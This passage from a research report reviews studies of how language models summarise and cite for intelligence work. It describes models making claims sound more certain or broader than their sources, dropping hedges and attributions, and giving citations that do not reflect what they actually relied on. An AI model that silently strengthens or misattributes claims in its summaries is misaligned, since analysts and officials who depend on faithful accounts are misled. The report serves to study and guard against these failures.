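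They also had the five original models rewrite 500 whole abstracts and 800 whole X-ray findings sections. The models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims in the abstracts but only 2% to 5% of those in the X-ray reports. In the abstracts, increases in certainty outnumbered decreases by between 3 to 1 and 11 to 1, a much stronger tendency toward increases than in single sentences.

The whole-document figures are less reliable because the judge first had to match each original claim to a part of the new text, and the researchers checked this matching on 160 specially written pairs but not against human readers. The rates also cover only claims that have a counterpart in the new text. If a model deleted the sentence "We have low confidence in this judgment", the measure would probably miss it.

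### Conclusions that grow wider

A claim can also become too strong by covering more than the evidence did. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They checked for three signs of a wider conclusion: dropping the group or number studied, so that a result about the patients in a trial became a statement about a treatment; putting a past result into the present tense; and turning a finding into a recommendation.

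One abstract reported that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients and omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

The wider summaries often still contained "may" or "suggests", so a check for missing hedges alone would pass them. It would also pass "The plant may make rocket fuel" when the cousin had described only one workshop.

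The researchers also tried telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies. The table gives the share of summaries with a wide conclusion for 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had a wide conclusion.

| Model | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 89% | 93% |
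| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made summaries less accurate for every model except Claude. The researchers suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have prompted it, just as telling people not to think of something can bring it to mind, but they did not test this.

A summary that makes a broader claim than its source can still be correct. Peters and Chin-Yee checked only whether the original made the broader claim, not whether the evidence would have justified it. That is the right test for an intelligence summary, because the analyst decides how far a judgment extends. The models they tested date from 2023 to early 2025, and companies have since replaced them.

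### Careful human writers as a yardstick

People had already written news versions of the research findings in the certainty tests. Belem and colleagues ran the same judge on these versions, and it found a change of certainty in 23.9% of them, compared with 44% to 75% of the models' versions.

The researchers do not call this a controlled comparison. The human writers were not following the researchers' instructions, and may have had extra context, editors with their own aims and professional habits to follow. A fair comparison would give people and models the same sentences and the same task, and nobody has yet run one.

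Peters and Chin-Yee had GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarise 100 medical articles that experts had already summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they drew broad conclusions. The models' summaries had nearly five times the experts' odds of doing so.

The experts were specialists writing for other specialists, as many intelligence analysts do. A university press office might have done no better than the models. The gap might also have been narrower if the researchers had told the models to write as experts.

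### What a word limit removes

*Facts Without Rules* shows what models drop first when a summary has to be short. Models condensed brief workplace conversations that contained facts, hedges such as "probably", and remarks that tied a fact to a person, such as "Alex told me this privately". A judge scored how well the summaries preserved each item, from 0 (absent) to 1 (intact).

| Item | GPT-5 mini, no strict limit | GPT-5 mini, 25 words | DeepSeek-R1 32B, no strict limit | DeepSeek-R1 32B, 25 words |
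|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts needed for the task | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Hedges | 0.94 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Who told whom | 0.93 | 0.29 | 0.86 | 0.08 |

The limit was not very strict, because the conversations averaged only 29 words. The scores are rough because there were only 14 hedges and 10 remarks about who told whom, but the facts survived almost perfectly, while the words that qualified them did not. A one-line summary of the dossier would probably keep the claim about rocket fuel and drop the mention of the cousin.

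Condensing can also make a poor source sound professional. Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, asked a model whether long Japanese YouTube videos about health were sound or misleading. The model recognised 63 of the 64 misleading videos from full transcripts, 32 from summaries, and 55 from relevant sentences extracted with their wording unchanged.

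Both tentative words and words of certainty became rarer in the summaries, so they had not simply become more assertive. The summaries contained fewer of the speakers' conversational hedges and less emotional language, and technical and institutional terms became more prominent. The model therefore received text that looked more like a report and less like someone rambling.

The study used small, older models (Qwen2 with 7 billion parameters wrote the summaries), one researcher assigned all the labels, and only 10 of the 74 videos were sound. The classifier also leaned towards "misleading" when it had the full text and wrongly rejected 6 of the 10 sound videos. Still, analysts should ask whether a model's tidy summary of an informant's statement hides signs they would have used to judge the informant.

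### Choosing a probability word

A model can also get these words wrong when an analyst gives it a number and lets it choose the phrase. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested nine models on this task. Each prompt contained 100 estimates of the probability of an event, such as a flood. The model had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how uncertain the prediction was.

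A model scored close to 1 if it used stronger phrases for higher figures and drew on the whole range of phrases. On likelihood, GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 and the next best, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, scored 0.78. On uncertainty, GPT-5.4 scored 0.37 and no model exceeded 0.40. The models kept choosing middling phrases such as "somewhat certain" regardless of the data. Stating the key figures in the prompt did not help.

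The low uncertainty scores are partly due to the test itself. Even the most scattered estimates typically lay within about seven percentage points of their average, so a model had little reason to choose "completely uncertain", and it lost points for phrases it never used. With a different measure of spread, GPT-5.4's uncertainty score rose to 0.57, still far below its likelihood score.

ODNI also distinguishes likelihood from confidence. This evidence suggests that a strong model can turn a percentage into the right likelihood term, but the analyst should set the confidence level.

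### Why models do it

Shorter sentences have less room for hedges, and Belem and colleagues found that shorter rewrites were more likely to sound too certain. But length explains only part of the effect, because even among rewrites within one word of the original's length, several models made roughly half of the news sentences more certain.

Models may also strengthen claims by imitating the style of a genre. Haiku and Gemini often used phrases from science journalism, such as "Scientists have", and stronger verbs such as "discovered". GPT-5.4 nano mostly kept the researchers' own "We find" and distorted less. If models have learned that news sounds confident, asking them to write like a newspaper would lead them to strengthen claims. This fits the difference in distortion between paraphrases and news-style rewrites, but it cannot explain why plain paraphrases of X-ray reports also sounded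 more certain than the originals, since radiologists hedge by convention.

The researchers also tested whether models strengthen claims they already accept. They asked the models how much they agreed with each finding, compared the answers with the changes in certainty, and found almost no relationship.

After their basic training, most chatbots go through a stage in which people or other models rate their replies, and the raters may prefer confident ones. A 2024 study by Zhou and colleagues, which Belem and colleagues cite, found that a preference for words of certainty appears after this stage, and that the rating data penalise expressions of doubt. That study used question answering, so it does not show that the same training changes rewriting. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) attributes summaries that silently alter a document's claims to training of this general kind. Its categories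 include claims that are weakened, so such training may not always push summaries towards certainty.

Random variation is a poor explanation for dropped or strengthened caveats, though the evidence conflicts. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters a model's choice of words. Peters and Chin-Yee found that setting it to zero cut the odds of an overly broad conclusion by 76%. Belem and colleagues found that removing chance made certainty distortion 9% to 20% more common. The two studies tested different models and measured different faults, so an agency would have to try both settings on its own documents.

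### Asking the model to keep the caveats

To reduce distortion, Belem and colleagues added three instructions to their science prompts, one after another, telling the models to keep the meaning, to invent nothing and to "preserve the degree of certainty in the original text". With all three, the average share of distorted paraphrases fell from 50.6% to 40.1%, and the share of distorted news sentences from 64.3% to 41.9%.

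Only the instruction about certainty changed the direction of the errors, making increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. The share of paraphrases that were more certain than the original fell from 27% to 19%, while the share that were less certain fell only from about 24% to 21%. An agency that looked at the average certainty of its summaries would conclude that the prompt had solved the problem, although about 40% of individual sentences still sounded too certain or not certain enough.

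Telling a model to keep caveats can help more when the summary doesn't have to be brief. In *Facts Without Rules*, telling DeepSeek-R1 to keep all qualifying remarks raised their survival score from 0.78 to 0.95 in summaries without a strict length limit. GPT-5 mini already scored 0.98 and did not improve. A bulletin that allows one line per item would lose much of this benefit.

Belem and colleagues propose comparing each rewrite with its source and rejecting those that change the certainty, but they have not tested this. *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) contains a checklist that a second model could use to make this comparison. Its questions include whether the summary omits words like "may" or "suggests", whether it still presents "likely" claims as likely, and whether it still attributes claims to the people who made them. Human readers agreed only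 weakly about certainty, so many of the checker's alarms would be disputable, and an agency would have to decide how large a change is worth an analyst's time.

Companies could also train models to hedge better, but most of that research is about the model's own uncertainty, whereas a summary has to convey the analyst's. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trains models to hedge their answers to questions when they are unsure. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) reviews evidence that models' hedges don't reliably reflect how certain they are. A model could report its own doubts perfectly and still omit the analyst's from a summary.

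### Confidence as a separate field

If software stored the confidence level separately from the sentence, as in the typed records that kept models from laundering weak claims, a rewrite could not change it. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* partly supports this approach. In systems where one model's output feeds the next, it found that attaching a signal of the first model's uncertainty made the next model less overconfident in every case tested.

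*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* points out that a single confidence score cannot show whether the doubt comes from thin evidence, conflicting sources or an ambiguous question. *LProp* (2026) adds that a score does not convey the alternatives the first model considered, which the next model would need in order to change course. For the plant, "low confidence" is less useful than "low confidence, because the claim rests on one untested informant, and the tanks would also suit a paint factory".

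*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* proposes passing on part of the model's internal state, the numbers it calculates before choosing its words. That might help another model, but an official cannot read those numbers and an inspector could not audit them. An intelligence agency would do better with a sentence from the analyst that the software copies word for word.

The field also has to stay attached to the right claim. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) warns that a confidence value may survive a handoff but lose its link to what it qualifies. If a model merges the judgments about the rocket fuel and the new tanks into one sentence, readers can no longer tell which one "low confidence" describes. A form also doesn't help much if the model fills it in poorly. In *Facts Without Rules*, a structured form preserved 0.83 of DeepSeek-R1's qualifying remarks, less than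 the plain instruction to keep them.

### Whether the results apply to intelligence estimates

These experiments used research findings, X-ray reports, health videos, office conversations and simulated forecasts, and none rewrote an intelligence estimate. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review, found no paper in which a system fully met the standard of traceable claims, calibrated confidence, visible disagreement and review by an analyst. It also describes a test in which models drafted reports on computer attackers. The models produced usable structured drafts of the simpler stages, but none produced work that analysts would accept for complex cases. One weakness was that they had trouble conveying confidence without misleading the reader.

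Belem and colleagues suggest that models changed sentences about X-rays less because the patients were unfamiliar, so the models had no stock phrasing to use. The same may apply to intelligence about a secret factory. But short formats, several rounds of rewriting and a house style that favours a strong opening line could increase distortion.

Intelligence agencies have an advantage over hospitals and newspapers because ODNI has already standardized the vocabulary for expressing uncertainty. Simple software without a language model could compare a summary with the assessment and flag any changed likelihood term or missing confidence level. It would catch the change from "unlikely" to "little chance" and the missing "low confidence". Scope limits have no fixed wording, so the analyst would still have to check for herself that the summary kept the workshop and the spring.

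## Whether citations let a reader check the sources

An analyst has to find the original sentence to check whether a summary kept the cousin's "may". Many chatbots and search tools now print references beside their sentences to make this easier. A reference helps only if the cited passage supports the sentence and the reader checks it. Even then, the reader may not learn that several cited reports go back to one man.

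### How models produce citations

The most direct way to add citations is for the software to number the retrieved passages and tell the model to put the relevant number after each sentence as it writes. Alternatively, once the answer is finished, the software can search for the passage that best matches each sentence.

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark called ALCE and used it to test two ways of adding citations to ChatGPT's answers to ambiguous factual questions. When ChatGPT wrote from retrieved passages and cited them as it went, the citations fully supported 74% of its sentences. When it answered from memory and the software added passages afterwards, the citations fully supported 27%. Both sets of answers contained nearly the same share of the correct facts (40% and 38%), so many correct sentences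 in the second set had citations that did not support them.

Adding citations to a finished answer works better if the model wrote that answer from the retrieved passages. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a small model that inserts citations into other models' finished answers. Its citations were accurate more often than those Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) wrote for itself (66% against 58%), but they fully supported fewer sentences (55% against 61%).

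Some services tie each citation to an exact stretch of text. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) mentions one from Anthropic that records which characters of the source document a citation refers to. An analyst who clicks on such a citation goes straight to the line about the plant instead of searching a long file for it.

Systems that write long research reports also pass material from one model to another. In the system that *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) examines, the model that writes the report works from a plan, several one-page notes by other models and a numbered list of web addresses. The plan usually has no citations, and each note has its own numbering, so "3" can mean different pages in different notes. A reference in the final report may therefore be wrong because a note was wrong or because the writing model mixed up the numbering.

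### Precision and recall

Researchers often score citations with two measures from *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023). Citation recall is the share of sentences fully supported by their citations. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they follow.

| Sentence | Cites | Support |
|---|---|---|
| An informant says the plant may make rocket fuel | Reports 1 and 2 | Both support it |
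| New tanks have appeared at the plant | Report 4 | Supports it |
| Production began last year | Report 3 | Does not support it |

Two of the three sentences have full support, so recall is 67%. Three of the four citations are accurate, so precision is 75%. A model could protect its recall by citing every report after every sentence, but its precision would fall. A citation that supports only part of a sentence still counts as accurate if the sentence's other citations support the rest. For example, "The plant may make rocket fuel and has new tanks" could cite Reports 1 and 4, and both citations would count as accurate.

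In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had people check answers from four search engines that used language models: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, 51.5% of the sentences were fully supported by their citations, and 74.5% of the citations were accurate. Answers that people found more useful tended to have less accurate citations. The researchers suspected this was because engines that copied closely from web pages cited them accurately but answered the question less well.

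Gao and colleagues replaced the human checkers with a model that decides whether one text implies another, so that researchers could score thousands of answers. Around half of the answers that ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave to open-ended questions lacked full support from the sources they cited. Companies have since replaced both systems.

### Whether the model used the passage it cites

Precision and recall measure citation support, which is whether the cited passage backs the sentence. Citation faithfulness is whether the model relied on that passage to write the sentence. A model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany can state this from memory and then cite any passage that agrees, so the citation is correct but not faithful.

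Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, tested whether Command R+, a Cohere model trained to answer from retrieved documents, cites documents only because they contain matching words. They took short phrases that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added them without context to other documents, and asked the same questions again. A bare phrase is no reason to cite a document, so a new citation to one of the altered documents suggests that the model was only matching words.

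The model cited the altered document 12% of the time when that document was chosen at random, 57% when it was relevant but the model had not cited it before, and 55% when the model had cited it for something else.

The paper's abstract describes the 57% as a share of citations, but it is the rate at which one model cited planted phrases in one condition. Some of the relevant documents might also have supported the statement without the planted phrase. The paper acknowledges that its test does not observe how the model reached its answer. The test shows that a correct citation can be a poor guide to what the model used, but it does not show how common this is in current models.

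An official who only wants to confirm a sentence needs a cited source that supports it. Faithfulness, meaning that the model used the source it cited, matters when an agency withdraws a report. If a model took its claim from Report 1 but cited the newspaper, a search for summaries that rely on Report 1 would miss this one. ICD 206 in effect requires faithfulness, because analysts must cite any source on which a judgment depends. A model could also describe a real site using press coverage from its training data but cite a secret report, making old speculation look like a new finding.

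Wallat and colleagues point out that citations are unfaithful by design when software looks for them after the answer is written. For citations produced along with the answer, they suggest changing the relevant information in the cited document. If the model relied on that information, it should then write something different or turn to other evidence. In the dossier, the model could turn to another copy of the cousin's remark, so this test would mislead the analyst just as deleting Report 1 from her matrix would.

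### News answers and medical references

In late May and early June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity and rated 2,709 answers. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the resulting study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), reports that 31% of the answers had significant sourcing problems, such as claims missing from the cited page or no source at all. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Across all four assistants, 20% of the answers had significant accuracy problems.

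The questions came with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which may have worsened the results. BBC/EBU suspect that this request led Gemini to write phrases like "according to Radio France" without linking to anything from Radio France. Gemini made false or uncheckable claims about its sources in 54% of its answers, and no other assistant did so in more than 4%. Answers from paid versions, or to questions without the request, might have been better.

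Some of the individual faults would be serious in intelligence work. ChatGPT and Copilot both cited a Czech site that, according to the Czech broadcaster, the army's secret service had identified as spreading Russian disinformation. Perplexity found nothing on a Georgian broadcaster's site about an alleged Nazi salute by Elon Musk, but treated the missing report as a denial and wrote that "according to" the site he had not made one.

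Gemini's answer to the question about Musk attributed one claim to a Wikipedia page without linking to it. The page credited "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in Le Monde, so the reader could not find out who had made the claim. The Finnish broadcaster Yle also complained of "ceremonial citations", which give an impression of research but do not support the text, and of assistants that present blogs and established news organisations as equally reliable.

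Invented references have become rare in at least one field. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,863 citations that AI agents gave in answers to biomedical questions and found that about 35 (0.7%) did not exist. Most of the tested systems almost never invented one, but GLM-5.1 did so more often, mainly when it supplied clinical trial numbers from memory. However, a model used as a judge rated 15.9% of the real references as not supporting the claim. The judge was GLM-5.1, one of the tested models, and it read only titles and abstracts, so it may have rejected some papers whose support was in the main text. Even if the true figure is lower, checking only that the documents exist would have missed nearly all the bad citations.

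### Long research reports

Onweller and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC had 14 models search the web and write cited reports on 130 questions. Software checked whether each cited link worked. A model then judged whether the cited page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the specific facts. The table gives the results for nine of the models.

| Model | Link worked | Page was relevant | Page supported the claim |
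|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 99% | 91% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 90% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| OSS-120B | 84% | 69% | 24% |

GPT-5.4's links nearly always led to a page about the right subject, but the page supported the claim less than half the time. A reader who only glanced at the page would probably accept the citation.

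The last column, which the researchers call factual accuracy, measures whether the cited page supports a claim, and an unsupported claim may still be true. The scores may also be too low, because the software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it. If a model meant the citation for the last sentence only, the others would count against it. The judge was also a model, which the researchers calibrated by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models since the test.

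Onweller and colleagues also varied how many searches and other tool calls a model could make. When the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. At every setting, more than 92% of the links worked and led to relevant pages. These results suggest that a model's citations could become less dependable as it reads more, which matters because an agency may want a model to read hundreds of reports. Banerjee and colleagues found that models answered better with whole documents, but this does not contradict the results above, since their questions had short answers and needed only a few facts.

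### Claims that are stronger than the cited passage

A cited passage can be relevant but too weak to support the claim it is cited for. *Relevant Is Not Warranted* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "citation laundering". That use of "laundering" is narrower than this report's because it concerns one claim and one passage. In one of the paper's examples, a passage states that men may have been more susceptible to a historical plague, and an answer cites it for the claim that they were. In another, the passage gives a range of 1.5 to 2.0 for the number of people each Ebola patient infects, and the answer gives only 2.0.

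The main results on the ForceBench benchmark cover 198 pairs of claims. Each pair comes with a passage that justifies one claim but not the other, slightly stronger one. The stronger claim might turn a link into a cause, remove a "may", cover a wider group, present an old fact as current or replace a range with a single figure. Four models (Qwen 3.6 Flash, GLM 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5) scored how well the passage supported each claim. A model failed if it scored the stronger claim at least as high as the justified one.

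The models failed in 47% of cases when the prompt asked only about support, and in 24.5% when it asked whether the claim was stronger than the evidence allowed. Ties counted as failures, and the plain prompt allowed only three scores, so some failures may be due to the coarse scale. But the models failed in 51% of cases when given an irrelevant set of criteria, so the improvement came from asking about strength and not just from a longer prompt.

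A simple program that looked for lost words such as "may" and for ranges reduced to one number failed in 23% of cases, about as often as the models with the better prompt. Wang and colleagues designed it around the same five kinds of change, yet it failed on 44% of the pairs that involved dates. An agency could run a program like this on every summary with little computing power, then ask a model specifically about the strength of the summary's claims. ForceBench measures how well models judge citations, not how often they overstate a source when they write.

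### A perfect score with one source

Suppose the model writes "Three reports indicate that the plant may make rocket fuel" and cites Reports 1, 2 and 3. Each report supports the sentence, so precision and recall are both 100%. The "may" is intact, so the sentence would pass a check like ForceBench. If the model relied on all three reports, the citations are faithful too. The sentence can meet all these standards even if all three reports go back to one remark by the informant's cousin.

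The usual measures cannot detect when cited passages copy one another, because they compare sentences with passages but never passages with each other. Gao and colleagues chose not to penalise redundant citations, partly because human writers often cite extra sources to seem more credible. A copy supports a sentence as well as the original does, so citing it never lowers the score. Software that adds citations afterwards by looking for matching passages would also tend to find copies. Wang and colleagues exclude the authority of a source and the combination of several sources from their test. In LaunderBench, a model could cite all four confident pages about the invented alloy and score perfectly, even though they repeat one hobbyist's guess.

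Unlike a link, an endnote that follows ICD 206 should show that Report 1 comes from an untested informant. But information about corroboration belongs in the optional source summary statement, so a model could write flawless endnotes and still leave the reader thinking there are three sources.

Auditors could add a third number, the count of separate origins behind each sentence. The sentence above would score 100% for precision, 100% for recall and "one or two" for origins, because Reports 1 and 2 may share an informant. Counting origins, unlike measuring precision and recall, requires auditors to know how the reports are related. The toolkit that BBC/EBU published with their study takes a small step in this direction by listing misattributed syndicated content as a type of error.

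Citations can still help an analyst find a shared origin. If she opens the cited newspaper article and sees that its officials had read a foreign service's report, she has a reason to look at Report 2 again.

### Tools that trace an answer to its evidence

Several research groups have built tools that point to pieces of text smaller than a document or page. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) work with journalists compiling a database of police use of force from more than 1.5 million pages. The journalists need to check the names a model extracts from long case files.

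In one experiment, models listed the sentences behind their answers, then answered the same questions with only those sentences as evidence. GPT-4o gave the same answer 74% of the time, GPT-4o mini 65% and Gemini 2 Flash 53%. A reader who relied on these lists would often check the wrong part of the file.

The program BLIP finds a set of sentences that reproduces the answer, where removing any one sentence would change it. Testing one sentence at a time would take over two hours for a document of about 9,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), so BLIP quickly narrows the text before removing single sentences. The total cost is close to the cost of asking the original question.

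This comes closer to faithfulness than an ordinary citation, because the model can get its answer from those sentences. It doesn't prove that the model did so when it had the whole text. A minimal passage could also be too small for intelligence work. If the question is whether the plant may make rocket fuel, the line that mentions fuel is enough to reproduce the answer, so BLIP could discard the F3 rating and the paragraph about the cousin. BLIP can also look for several minimal sets. For the dossier, it might return one from each of the three reports, which would look like three pieces of evidence. An agency would have to attach the source's rating and origin to whatever passage the tool selects.

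*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey et al., 2026) describes a tool for researchers that works with claims instead of sentences. It splits both a model's answer and the scientific papers behind it into separate claims and pieces of evidence, then matches them. It marks claims in the answer that have no support and claims in the papers that the answer left out. Marking omissions could be very useful for sourcing. It might show the analyst that her summary omits Report 1's statement that "the source heard this from his cousin."

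### Whether readers check

Martin-Boyle and colleagues tested PaperTrail with 26 researchers, who each edited model-written text in two tasks, one using PaperTrail and the other using a version with ordinary source citations. The researchers trusted the model significantly less after using PaperTrail, but they changed its text no more than they did with ordinary citations and were no more or less confident in the result. They liked the idea of a detailed breakdown but found the screen cluttered and were short of time.

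The study was small, and the amount of editing is an indirect measure of checking, because someone may check a sentence carefully and find nothing to change. Still, it suggests that a warning on the screen does not by itself make people check more carefully. An analyst on a deadline may also notice that a claim lacks support and leave it in.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues review a more encouraging experiment by Kim and colleagues, who found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources that people could verify reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones. Sources may therefore help where a persuasive explanation does not, as long as they contain something that exposes the error. The newspaper article about the plant would confirm the claim for anyone who didn't ask where its officials got it.

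Surveys of news readers suggest that many people seldom follow the links. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that 4% of all respondents in a Reuters Institute survey of 27 markets said they always or often clicked from a chatbot to the original source. Press Gazette's *News publishing trends for 2026* gives a figure of 42%, but only for the small minority of people who use chatbots for news. In an earlier survey, Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a third of people who had seen AI answers in search results said they always or often clicked the links, and 37% said they sometimes did.

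People may overstate how often they click, and some click to read more about a subject, not to check a claim. Trained analysts have stronger reasons to check, but none of these studies tested them. The officials who receive their assessments usually can't open the raw reports. A citation number shows them only that a document exists, so the analyst has to describe the source in the sentence itself, for example as "one untested informant, quoting a relative."

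## What is known from use in intelligence services and police forces

An analyst who drafts with a language model can still describe each source in the sentence itself, but outsiders can rarely tell whether she does. Intelligence services have disclosed little about how they use these models, mostly in speeches. Police forces face closer public scrutiny. In October 2025 a British force gave local officials a report that mentioned a football match a chatbot had invented, and a police inspectorate and a parliamentary committee later worked out how the match got into the report.

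### What agencies have disclosed

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said on 9 April 2026 that the agency had more than 300 AI projects the previous year and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). He was speaking at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank.

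Accounts of that report differ. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes a report that no human helped write. SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, the host's summary of the event, calls it "AI-assisted", which could mean that an analyst wrote it with some help. Defense One's wording falls between the two, and its account does not identify the report's subject or readers. All three accounts rely on the same speech, so they are not independent sources.

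The table separates what agencies already do from what they have announced. The NSA is the US agency that intercepts communications, and MI6 is Britain's foreign intelligence service.

| Agency | Use of AI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | OSIRIS, a platform that summarises open-source material and has a chatbot for analysts | In use |
| CIA | Generating an intelligence report | Done for the first time in 2025 |
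| CIA | AI "coworkers" that help to draft key judgments | Planned within two years |
| CIA | Officers managing teams of AI agents | Planned within ten years |
| NSA | Helping analysts to sift large stores of data | An aim in September 2026 |
| NSA | A new mission centre for AI | Planned, with work due to start in October 2026 |
| MI6 | Unspecified | In use by 2024 |

OSIRIS is the clearest confirmed case of the kind of summary this report examines. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* reports that OSIRIS uses language models to condense vast amounts of open-source data. Many press stories are copies, so such a platform has to group them before summarising, or its summaries may present one news-agency report as several.

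The evidence on the NSA concerns its intentions. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) quotes the agency's cybersecurity chief as expecting work that takes days or weeks to go "much faster". Less than a week later, *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a plan for five mission centres.

Ellis's plan for the CIA bears more directly on sourcing. The AI coworkers would help to draft key judgments, edit text for clarity and compare drafts with tradecraft standards, though he promised that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts". Using AI to draft key judgments is risky because busy officials may read nothing else. Editing for clarity is also risky because it can remove signs of uncertainty, as the deletion of "we judge" from the 2002 white paper on Iraq showed.

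A model that checks drafts against the standards could catch a missing confidence level or a probability word from the wrong part of the scale. It would be worse at catching claims slightly stronger than their evidence, as Wang and colleagues found, and it would miss that sources share an origin if the draft does not mention it.

Ellis also said that the CIA "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI and that it wanted several suppliers. Having several protects the agency if one withdraws or imposes conditions. But Jiao and colleagues found that models differ greatly in how they treat weak sources. An agency would need to repeat its sourcing tests each time it changed models, and an analyst used to a careful model might not notice the switch.

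These plans are a sharp change from 2024. *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024), by SCSP and the Australian think tank ASPI, describes managers who banned generative AI or confined it to narrow uses such as summarising documents. The managers seem to have regarded summarising as safe. The two think tanks thought it was well within the models' abilities and wanted agencies to be more ambitious. Later experiments suggest that both the managers and the think tanks underestimated the risk, because models drop attributions and strengthen claims when they summarise.

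### Which rules apply

ICD 206, the US directive on sourcing, requires the same endnotes in an assessment whether an analyst drafts it with a model or alone. It is less clear whether the directive covers a report that a model wrote by itself, because ODNI's definition of a covered product assumes that an agency's analysts created it. An agency could argue that such a report is exempt because no analyst wrote it, or that it is covered because whoever reviewed it takes the analyst's place. The second reading is better, because officials who receive the report need its sources just as much.

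MeriTalk described a December 2024 standard on citing AI-generated reports and services. Such a citation usefully shows the reader that a model was involved, but citing an AI summary is not the same as citing the raw reports. For the rocket fuel plant, an endnote that named only the summary would hide the informant and his cousin as completely as having no endnote. ICD 206, by contrast, calls for analysts to cite the most original source they can.

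How much people must do themselves is less settled. Insurance Journal (2026), covering a speech by CIA Director John Ratcliffe, mentions guidelines that did not directly answer how much human involvement the use of AI tools would require. Ratcliffe's prepared text, which the CIA published as *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026), says that "only people can decide which path to follow". But the person deciding may have read only the summary. Colin Powell decided for himself what to tell the United Nations in 2003, without having heard the doubts about Curveball.

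Ratcliffe did not mention sourcing in the speech, but he announced an effort to standardise the agency's data and make it easier to search. This could help if it puts each report's rating, origin and recall notice into fields that software can read.

He also said that the CIA would "take smart risks, experiment, and course correct as we go". This approach makes sense for tools whose mistakes soon become visible, such as a program that crashes. Laundered claims are much harder to notice, because many intelligence judgments are never confirmed or refuted, and a laundered claim that happens to be true looks like a success. The CIA recalled Curveball's reports more than a year after the invasion of Iraq. To correct course, an agency would have to compare a sample of summaries with the raw reports rather than wait for events to expose a mistake.

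### What practitioners argue

Gerald McMahon, a senior intelligence analyst in the US government, spent a year as a fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center. In *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, McMahon (2024) examines whether AI can meet ICD 203, the directive on analytic standards, and who owns an analysis that AI helped to produce. Ownership matters for more than credit or blame, because someone has to be able to answer when a colleague asks how a source could know what he reported. An analyst who has read only the model's text, and not the raw reports, can do little more than repeat the claim.

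In *AI and Expertise*, an article in the September 2026 issue of the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence*, a counterintelligence analyst who uses the pen name William Martin defines intelligence as a form of delegation. Decision-makers hand over their "senses and sense-making" to a service because they cannot sit in on a foreign government's deliberations or watch its missiles themselves. If that is right, an analyst who has a model summarise her reports delegates part of the work a second time, and the record of where each claim came from has to survive both steps. The second step is harder to supervise because an analyst usually knows what she left out of an assessment and can tell an official who asks, but she may not know what the model left out of its summary.

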